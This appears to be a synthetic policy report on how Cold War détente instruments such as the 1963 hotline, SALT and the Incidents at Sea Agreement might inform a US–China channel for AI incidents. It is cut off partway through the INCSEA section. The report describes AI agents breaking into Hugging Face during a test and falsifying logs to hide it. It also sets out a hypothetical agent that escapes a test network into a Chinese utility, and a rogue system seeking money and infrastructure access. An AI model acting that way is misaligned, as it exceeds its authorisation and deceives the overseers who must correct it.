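# Cold War détente precedents for managing AI competition

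## What détente was and how it is compared with AI

Détente was the easing of Cold War tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, roughly from the late 1960s to 1979. The two governments kept building weapons and backing opposite sides in wars in Vietnam, the Middle East and Africa, but they also signed a series of agreements to keep their rivalry from ending in nuclear war. Some writers now look to Cold War agreements for ways to manage the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), and the historian Niall Ferguson has called for a new détente.

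Détente is French for "relaxation"; the Russian equivalent is *razryadka*. According to the historian Siegelbaum, in *Détente*, diplomats had used the word since at least the early twentieth century, and it only gradually became the usual name for superpower relations under Presidents Nixon and Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, so the period has no exact dates. Siegelbaum places the relative cooperation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. The University of North Carolina's Cold War site extends the period to 1979, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, but also counts a 1963 test-ban treaty among détente's results. The hotline between Washington and Moscow also dates from 1963 and is best seen as a forerunner.

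Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State who had negotiated much of the policy, explained détente to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1974. He called it "a continuing process, not a final condition" and named four elements: written principles of conduct, political talks to settle disputes, economic relations, and arms control negotiations (Ford Library Museum, 1974). He told the senators that the principles were only a yardstick for judging Soviet behaviour, not a contract or a guarantee. His case did not rely on Soviet goodwill, because he thought the relationship would be stable if both sides gained from it overall, even if the gains were not balanced on each issue every day. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* describes the result as "managed competition with guardrails".

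### Arms control, with and without détente

Arms control is a narrower idea than détente, and strategists had worked it out before détente began. The definition that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls the most widely used comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They observed that the military relation between enemies is never pure conflict, because both sides have an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. They defined arms control as cooperation toward those three aims.

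Disarmament aims to reduce weapons, but this definition of arms control does not require reductions. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article, gives the same three aims and notes that the level of armament need not fall. Larsen (2002), in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, adds that states might agree to *increase* certain kinds of weapons if that made a crisis less dangerous.

Early theorists argued that more weapons could make countries safer, and Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* sets out their reasoning. If a surprise attack could destroy most of the other side's missiles on the ground, whoever strikes first gains a great deal. In a crisis, each government, even one that wants peace, has to consider that the other may be about to strike, and that the other has the same worry. At some point, a government may come to believe that it will be attacked unless it attacks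 first. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A government can reduce the fear by making its own retaliatory missiles hard to destroy, which may mean building new ones, and by letting the other side do the same. A reliable way to explain false alarms can also reduce it.

On this view, not every arms control measure is worth having. Donald Brennan, who edited another founding volume of 1961, proposed that a control measure should reduce the hazards of existing armament policy by more than the risk the measure itself introduces. A freeze that one side can secretly break might fail this test.

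Détente describes a whole political relationship, while arms control describes specific military cooperation that may or may not be part of one. The two overlapped heavily in the 1970s. *The Decade of Détente*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the arms control specialist Raymond Garthoff, who described the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as "the flagship of détente". But détente also included trade, joint cancer research and a docking of American and Soviet spacecraft. Arms control could also continue after détente ended. Brezhnev and President Carter signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate never ratified it, yet both superpowers kept to it, according to the history site Austria 1989.

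Scholars disagree about whether arms control needs détente, and the answer matters for any agreement between Washington and Beijing. Before about 1960, most people assumed that political tension had to ease first. Larsen explains that the founders of arms control theory rejected this because they thought the threat of nuclear annihilation outweighed every political and ideological difference, so governments could work on weapons and on their quarrels at the same time. Jervis accepts much of their theory but points to evidence that complicates it. Writing as the Cold War was ending, he noted that unprecedented progress in arms control had coincided with unprecedented liberalisation in the Soviet Union, and he credited more of the success to internal Soviet change than to technical or intellectual ingenuity. Both claims can be true of different agreements. The hotline came eight months after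 the Cuban missile crisis, without a general thaw, whereas deep cuts in weapons came only under Mikhail Gorbachev.

### The instruments, 1963 to 1979

Seven agreements matter for the comparison with AI, and they are of quite different kinds.

| Date | Instrument | What kind of instrument it was |
|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Hotline (Direct Communications Link) | A direct link between the two governments for use in emergencies |
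| September 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | A duty to guard one's own nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, and to warn the other side of dangerous incidents |
| April 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | A ban on a whole class of weapons, open to all states, with no inspections |
| May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) | A code of conduct for warships and aircraft operating near each other |
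| May 1972 | SALT I | Numerical limits on missile defences and missile launchers |
| August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | A political declaration by 35 states, including advance notice of large military manoeuvres |
| June 1979 | SALT II | Numerical limits on long-range missiles and bombers |

SALT I consisted of two agreements, which Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, describes as a treaty regulating missile defence and a five-year freeze on deploying additional offensive strategic weapons. Only the two SALT agreements in the table set numbers, although Cold War arms control is popularly remembered as haggling over missile totals. The hotline, the Accidents Measures Agreement, INCSEA and the Helsinki notices dealt with what the two sides told each other and how their forces behaved, without requiring either side to remove any ships, missiles or soldiers. The Helsinki notices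 are a confidence-building measure, a step that shows a rival that no attack is planned but does not limit anyone's forces.

### AI terms and the present competitors

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, which the developer adjusts by training the model on data. Training and running large models takes a great deal of computing power, or *compute*. People measure compute by the number of arithmetic operations, the number of specialised chips, or the electrical power a data centre draws.

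*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve. If it doubles in a year, a model that took 100 units of compute to train last year takes 50 this year. A limit on training compute would therefore permit increasingly capable models over time, even if everyone complied.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. Some definitions also require the model to be potentially dangerous. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, follows a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues in reserving the word "frontier" for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. A model that has fallen behind the leaders no longer meets the first definition but may still meet the second, because it keeps any dangerous abilities it had. An *open-weight model* is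 one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies afterwards.

As of October 2026, the main competitors in AI are American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American firms mostly do not release the weights of their best models. The two governments build none of these models, but in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents.

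### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Writers on AI have drawn on the nuclear age for at least a decade. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that do so. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that combined nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation" with "artificial intelligence", and checked the reference lists of the works she found. A work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defines broadly enough to include Cold War rivalry in general. She excluded works that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing law to particular military uses of AI.

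Because of these filters, the 43 works are good evidence of what people have drawn from the analogy but not of how often it misleads. An author who thinks nuclear history has nothing to offer seldom writes a detailed study of it.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- The early development of a transformative technology. Toby Ord's study of the atomic bomb belongs here. He describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, and concludes that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to buy time for safety work at the last moment, because rivals would be close behind.
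- International security and strategy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapt nuclear deterrence into a scheme in which rival states hold each other's AI infrastructure at risk, so that neither dares a unilateral bid for dominance. A model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues crosses a nuclear arms race with a patent race, and one of its results is that investment in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
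- International institutions and agreements. Many authors discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear material, and most of them stress how badly it would fit.
- Safety regulation inside one country. The models here are the regulators of nuclear power and aviation, and one proposal would have developers demonstrate in advance that their activities keep certain risks below a set threshold.

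Détente's instruments play a small part in this literature as Hatz describes it. She mentions the Biological Weapons Convention and several later treaties, and she notes that some authors fall back on transparency and confidence-building measures where formal verification looks impossible, but she does not mention the hotline, INCSEA or SALT. Most attention has gone to the 1940s, when governments considered handing the bomb to an international authority, and to the non-proliferation system with its inspectors. Those cases are much more ambitious than a hotline or a rule about how close warships may sail to each other.

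According to Hatz, critics of the analogy mostly cite five differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device. AI is digital and hard to detect. Private firms and other non-state actors do much of the research. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has yet affected opinion as Hiroshima did in 1945. AI also develops fast, in directions that are hard to foresee.

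Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy is still useful in several ways that do not depend on close similarity. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people state exactly how the strategic situations differ. It also allows people to discuss radical proposals, because statesmen once took equally radical ones seriously.

Her most interesting claim is that working out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI can itself teach us something. The IAEA is her main example. Writers who examined why the agency's methods would fail for AI repeatedly found that inspectors can follow uranium but struggle to follow software, and several concluded that an agreement should focus on something physical, namely the specialised chips. But Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, concede that chips are harder to detect than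 uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a model's trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

An analogy can be instructive even when it fails, but that is no reason to adopt the policy it suggests. A failure is also instructive only if its cause is clear, and often it is not. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, but the plan was never adopted. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe attribute this to a mixture of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Someone designing an AI agreement would draw different lessons from each account, and as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, there is only one case to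 go on.

### Five conditions

The critics' objections are more useful when stated as specific things that Cold War agreements had and an AI agreement might lack, as in the five conditions below. These conditions are this report's working test. Neither Hatz nor the arms control theorists propose them as a set, and nobody has checked them against a large sample of treaties.

1. Both sides must fear the same outcome (*a shared danger*), as Washington and Moscow did in June 1963, when Kennedy (1963) presented the hotline as a first step against war "by accident or miscalculation".
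2. Each side must be able to see whether the other is keeping its word (*visible compliance*), as American and Soviet satellites could when they photographed missile silos under SALT I.
3. The agreement must attach to something that keeps its meaning for as long as the limit lasts (*a stable thing to regulate*), which SALT II did not quite achieve, since, as Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* complained, it counted missiles and bombers just as more numerous and more accurate warheads were making that count beside the point.
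4. The governments that sign must control the people whose conduct the agreement restricts (*state control over those bound*), as they did under INCSEA, where the ships' captains were naval officers under orders.
5. The parties whose consent matters must be few enough to strike a bargain and keep it (*few enough parties*), as with SALT I, which two governments could settle between themselves.

An instrument need not meet all five conditions. The hotline hardly needed the second, visible compliance, because a government that let its own end fail would have lost the use of it too. Visible compliance matters much more for a ban or a numerical limit, and during détente it was hard to achieve for anything satellites could not photograph. The superpowers first agreed to mandatory on-site inspections in 1986 (Krepon 1998). The Biological Weapons Convention did not include them, and the Soviet Union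 ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

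## Hotlines and the US–China channel for AI incidents

The hotline was the earliest of the Cold War instruments and probably the cheapest. The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026, and journalists compared it to a red telephone. But the 1963 hotline carried no speech, and it differed from the popular image in other ways that matter to anyone who wants to copy it.

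### The Direct Communications Link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, ordinary diplomatic messages proved too slow. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, whose embassy gave its telegrams to a messenger and "could only pray" that he would go straight to the Western Union office without stopping to chat with a girl.

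Both governments had proposed faster communications before the Cuban missile crisis. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department account, the United States included fast communications between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added a similar measure to its own draft in July. But Moscow treated the measure as part of a programme for general and complete disarmament and would not agree to it separately. In December, after the crisis, American diplomats proposed adopting such measures one at a time, and six months later the two sides had an agreement. The crisis gave them a motive, but the agreement also depended on their willingness to separate one small measure from a very large negotiation.

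The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed in Geneva on 20 June, obliged each government to keep the hotline working continuously on its own territory and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government, but it did not require either government to reply.

The annex provided for telegraph machines with page printers, so the leaders exchanged text. The nickname "Red Phone", which EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* lists among the link's other names, is therefore misleading. Moscow wrote in Russian, Washington wrote in English, and each side translated what it received. Text suits a crisis between leaders who share no language, because a translator can check a doubtful phrase and the leader can reread the message with advisers before replying. An interpreter on a telephone has to translate every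 sentence on the spot. Written translation takes some minutes, but that delay hardly mattered compared with sending messages by Western Union messenger.

The main circuit of the Washington–Moscow hotline was a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. If it failed, operators were to switch to a radio circuit through Tangier. Each government gave the other four sets of its own teleprinters, and the Soviet Union bought its encoding machines from the United States.

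The hotline's messages were encrypted with keying tapes, strips of characters that a machine combined with a message to scramble it. The receiver needed a matching tape to read the message. Soviet officials prepared the tapes for Moscow's messages and passed them to the American embassy in Moscow, and American officials passed the tapes for Washington's messages to the Soviet embassy in Washington. Neither government had to reveal the codes that protected its other secrets, and anyone without a tape could neither read a message nor easily forge one.

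The American terminal was in the Pentagon, where military translators staffed it around the clock, and both ends tested the circuit every hour. When the line opened on 30 August 1963, the Americans first sent the typing-test sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog, followed by the numerals. This message showed whether every character was getting through.

Washington first made serious use of the link during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, to prevent misunderstanding of American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and an American carrier launched aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders would have seen American warplanes heading towards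 a war in which Moscow backed the Arab states, without being told why.

The two governments used the link again in the 1973 war and improved it three times. An agreement of September 1971 added two satellite circuits and more terminals. Under the *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union, they kept the original circuits running until the responsible agencies on both sides agreed that they were no longer needed. In July 1984, according to the notes to the *Memorandum of Understanding on the Direct Communications Link* (1984), Moscow accepted American proposals to add facsimile transmission so that leaders could send maps and drawings. Another modernisation followed in 1988. The State Department reasonably cites the upgrades as evidence of the link's value, though Ruhl points out that governments classify most crisis messages and that nobody can know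 what would have happened without the hotline.

### What a hotline cannot do

A hotline carries a message quickly and shows who sent it. This is useful when one government has seen something alarming and the other knows an innocent explanation. In early arms control theory's terms, a hotline can interrupt the reciprocal fear of surprise attack before either side acts on it. But the explanation has to be believable, and the recipient has to be willing to read it and respond.

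Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was easy to believe partly because Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet and could see where its aircraft went. The link also worked after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, but it helped much less and brought the two leaders no closer. President Carter used it to protest, and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter publicly called false.

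Between the United States and China, the difficulty has more often been getting an answer at all. Ruhl lists two publicly known lines, a Beijing–Washington hotline from 1998 and a telephone link between the two militaries, added in 2008. The military link reportedly proved useful in 2020, when American officials learned that Chinese commanders seriously feared an American attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." No attack followed, but outsiders cannot tell whether the call made any difference.

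In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues with Washington, including regular meetings under a 1998 agreement on maritime safety. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did not agree to restore military talks until November 2023.

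These cases suggest that Beijing sometimes refuses to talk as a way of showing displeasure, so a hotline may go unanswered when it is most needed. Ruhl accepts that China has ignored crisis lines but, unlike a sceptic, sees this as a reason for more effort. He argues that the Cuban missile crisis gave Washington and Moscow a shared culture of crisis communication, and that Washington and Beijing have more reason to build one because they lack it. The history only partly supports him, because the superpowers acquired that culture by nearly going to war.

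The two governments have at least acknowledged the problem. At the September summit that produced the AI channel, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### How the AI channel came about

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, but the official talks then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers have gone more than two years without another such dialogue. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

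US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to a Chinese delegation led by Vice Premier He Lifeng during trade talks in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Leaving out export controls resembles the American step of December 1962, since it allowed the two sides to discuss a small shared problem without first settling a large dispute.

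Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, drawing on Reuters, described two kinds of notice under discussion. In one, a government would warn that it had detected a rogue AI system operating anywhere in the world. In the other, a government would tell its rival that an autonomous system had done something the rival might mistake for an attack, which is close to what Johnson told Kosygin in 1967.

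China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the US had held their first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within the trade mechanism, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier. Some critics think trade talks are the wrong venue for discussing AI.

Trump and Xi met in Washington that same week. Beforehand, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and said China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observed that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The commitments appear instead in a White House fact sheet of 25 September and in a short dispatch the next day from China's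 state news agency, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) both reported the fact sheet.

| | White House, 25 September | Xinhua, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", which it says both sides agreed to call it | "Artificial intelligence (AI)" |
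| The talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| The channel | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The two accounts agree on nearly everything except the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If the channel's eventual rules used "SI", an official could argue that they didn't cover a break-in by an ordinary coding agent. The drafters could prevent this with a one-line definition, but neither government has published one so far.

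It soon looked uncertain whether the channel had even been settled. On 3 October, a week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose. This is consistent with the two countries having agreed to have a channel but not on what it would consist of.

Bessent gave the fullest official account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. He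 also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. In the Chinese account, as described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the two sides pledged greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi urged the two countries to work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI.

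On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Still, his tone had changed since September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

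### What the two governments left open

Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the White House had given no date for opening it. Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen announcements did not settle these points.

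A hotline agreement can work without specifying exactly when to use the line. American diplomats argued in a December 1962 working paper that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the hotline. They suggested reserving it for fast-moving military crises and left the rest to judgement. This worked because the heads of government, who made that judgement, would also be the first to learn of a military crisis.

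An AI incident will probably begin inside a company, where an engineer has to notice it, a manager has to decide that it is serious, and somebody has to know which official to call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Then they would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. On this view, each country would have to do much of the work on a US–China hotline separately.

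The experts VOA interviewed gave different thresholds for using the channel. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Triolo's trigger might lead to frequent alerts, which would help the staff at each end get used to each other but could expose information about companies' systems. Under Chan's, the staff might go years without a message and then have to send the first one during a disaster.

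Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is sensible, but an affected government may not know for days which kind of incident it is facing. She added that any incident involving nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly be reported to both leaders.

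The governments have also not said who will staff the line. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The 1963 memorandum required each government to designate an agency to maintain the link and pass messages on time. Trade negotiators have so far done much of the talking about the AI channel, and they are unlikely to be the right people to interpret server logs during an incident.

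No published text sets out what each side must do after an alert. The sender might have to provide further reports or evidence, or promise to shut the system down. The recipient might have to acknowledge the alert, or pause before retaliating. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but that its durability would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. A government will share less if it expects the other side to exploit what it learns.

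### An American agent in a Chinese utility

A hypothetical example shows where these gaps would cause harm. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software, websites and other computers. Suppose an American company is testing how well an unreleased agent can break into computer systems. The test runs on a practice network that is supposed to be cut off from the internet, but somebody has configured it wrongly. In 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models did break into a real company, the AI platform Hugging Face, during a test.

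At hour 0, 2 p.m. in Washington and 3 a.m. in Beijing, the agent finds and logs in to a poorly protected maintenance server belonging to an electricity distributor in a Chinese province. By hour 2 it has collected passwords and reached machines close to those that control the substations. The power stays on, but the utility's night staff see the logins, trace them to rented servers in Virginia, and wake their superiors.

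At hour 5 a monitoring program in the United States flags the outgoing traffic, and the company's engineers stop the agent. They do not know everything it did. Its own record may be incomplete or false, because the agents at Hugging Face, as VOA noted, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The lawyers ask whether the company has to tell anyone and whether an admission would expose it to claims. At hour 9, near midnight in Washington and noon in Beijing, an executive calls a contact in the federal government.

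Before the officials tell Beijing that the United States government had no part in the intrusion, they have to ask the American intelligence agencies whether that is true, which the company cannot do for them. The agencies might have their own operation in the same network, and they would be reluctant to tell someone from another department. If they say clearly that they were not involved, a message is ready at hour 12.

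A useful message would name the company, give the times the agent entered and stopped, and list the internet addresses and accounts it used and the Chinese machines it is known to have reached. It would say that no government agency ordered or knew of the intrusion, and what the company has not yet worked out. It would also name an engineer whom the Chinese side could question and give a fixed time for the next report. Washington would probably leave out exactly how the agent got in, because American utilities may run the same vulnerable software. It might also leave out how capable the unreleased model is.

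Beijing would have good reasons to doubt this. For ten hours its officials have been watching what appear to be preparations for an attack on the power supply, and a government caught making them would also blame a careless company. The message came after the Chinese had found the intruder, and Beijing cannot tell whether Washington knew earlier. Washington would be unlikely to readily accept that a similar Chinese attack was a private firm's mistake. In November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used for cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

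A message from Washington should make Beijing think the intrusion was more likely an accident only if Washington would be more likely to send that message after an accident than after a deliberate attack. The ratio of those two probabilities, multiplied by the odds of an accident before the message, gives the odds after it.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that Chinese analysts initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to send a bare denial after 90 per cent of accidents and 80 per cent of exposed attacks. A denial is then about 1.1 times as likely after an accident as after an attack, so it raises their confidence that the incident was an accident from 50 to 53 per cent. Now suppose the message includes an accurate list of the machines the agent reached. They might expect that after half of all accidents, because companies often do not know which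 machines were reached, but after only 5 per cent of attacks, because an attacker would be giving up its own access to them. The ratio is now 10, and their confidence rises to 91 per cent. The ratio matters more than the exact figures, and it stays close to one for any message a guilty sender can send without giving anything up.

A clever attacker could give up some footholds and keep others. If the analysts think that would happen after a quarter of attacks, the ratio falls to 2 and their confidence to 67 per cent. They would therefore compare the American list with their own findings, and a compromised machine missing from the list would look very bad, though the company might simply not have known about it. Washington must choose between a quick message that contains mistakes and a careful one that arrives after suspicion has hardened. It is probably best to send the message early and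 clearly mark what is still unconfirmed.

By hour 18, Beijing can check part of the American account itself. If the Americans say the agent stopped at 7:20 p.m. Washington time, the activity in the utility's network should have ended then. This is the case's closest parallel to the Soviet ships watching Johnson's aircraft, but it is weaker evidence, because a human intruder can also stop working on schedule.

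Washington may have heard nothing after 24 hours. Judging by the record since 2022, silence could mean that Beijing disbelieves the message, that its officials are still checking, or that they object to something else, such as the latest chip restrictions. American officials should keep sending reports anyway, because the follow-up reports are the part that Beijing can test.

### Proposals for an AI hotline

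Ruhl made his proposal in June 2024, more than two years before the governments adopted the idea. He would accept either a new hotline or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents over existing ones. Either arrangement should cover civilian as well as military systems. He also proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", modelled on the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, under which the governments would warn each other of incidents and could also give notice of major training runs and new military systems that use AI.

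In the hypothetical case, such an agreement would have required the American officials at hour 9 to send a message, but it would not have helped them learn of the incident sooner. Ruhl pointed to a 2023 executive order as a precedent. The order, then in force, required American companies to report certain training runs to their government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In one of Ruhl's scenarios, which his Cold War models did not have to cover, China learns that a leading AI laboratory in a third country has trained a system that is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to act together. A hotline would suit this case better than the utility break-in because neither government would be under suspicion and both would want the same outcome.

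In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Godek and Elmgren put more weight on what happens between crises. They want a standing body in which the two countries would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information, set notification procedures, and review each incident afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, while existing defence channels would deal with military AI. Industry representatives would matter in the utility case because only the company could answer most of Beijing's questions.

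Some analysts take the 1998 US–China maritime agreement as a model and conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime meetings met those criteria reasonably well, but Beijing still cancelled them in 2022. They later resumed, so the agreement is better evidence that a dialogue can recover from a political dispute than that it will continue during one.

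Steven Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. *Ahead of Beijing*, which Kelly wrote with Mark Beall around the May summit, describes their quiet preparatory work in Shanghai and Beijing, where they tested frameworks, built relationships and looked for common ground on loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape their operators' direction. At hour 13 of the invented case, it would help a good deal if the Chinese engineer reading the message had met the American named in it. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict.

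Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He argues that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. He still sees some use in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure.

The proposals differ on whether to settle definitions before relying on the line. Godek and Elmgren put definitions first among the body's functions, and Triolo's advice about domestic reporting also implies considerable groundwork. There is a practical case for opening a basic line now, with a few named duty officers on each side and regular test messages. The 1963 memorandum let the two agencies running the link develop and change its operating instructions by mutual agreement, without going back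 to their leaders. Washington and Beijing could start with a single agreed form for reporting an intrusion by an AI agent and let the duty officers revise it as they learn what they need to ask.

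## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and rules for autonomous forces

INCSEA, the 1972 code of conduct for American and Soviet warships and aircraft, aimed to make alarming events rarer, whereas a hotline helps governments deal with them after they happen. Several writers want similar rules for drones. The idea might also extend to AI agents that enter computer networks, though that would be much harder.

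### Collisions and mock attacks

On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the American aircraft carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing its crew. In the same period Soviet warships collided with the destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them from disrupting flights off the carrier *Hornet*. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) treats the two episodes as the culmination of nearly a decade of low passes, deliberate bumping and mock attacks. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, lists only what Soviet forces did, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, ships and aircraft of both countries made threatening movements.

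Some of this had a tactical purpose. A carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind while its aircraft take off and land, so a much smaller ship can interrupt flying by crossing its path. Mock attacks were more dangerous because a captain who sees a bomber heading for his ship cannot tell whether the attack is real until the aircraft releases a weapon, and if he waits that long he may lose the ship.

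The United States proposed talks in March 1968, two months before the bomber crashed. The Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970, and the delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. President Nixon's planned visit to Moscow gave them a deadline. David Winkler, a historian of the agreement, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023 that Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American delegation, took news of the visit to mean that they had a deal, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, four years to the day after the crash.

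### The rules

INCSEA first required captains to observe the letter and spirit of the international collision regulations, the ordinary traffic rules for ships. It then added duties for military ships and aircraft near each other:

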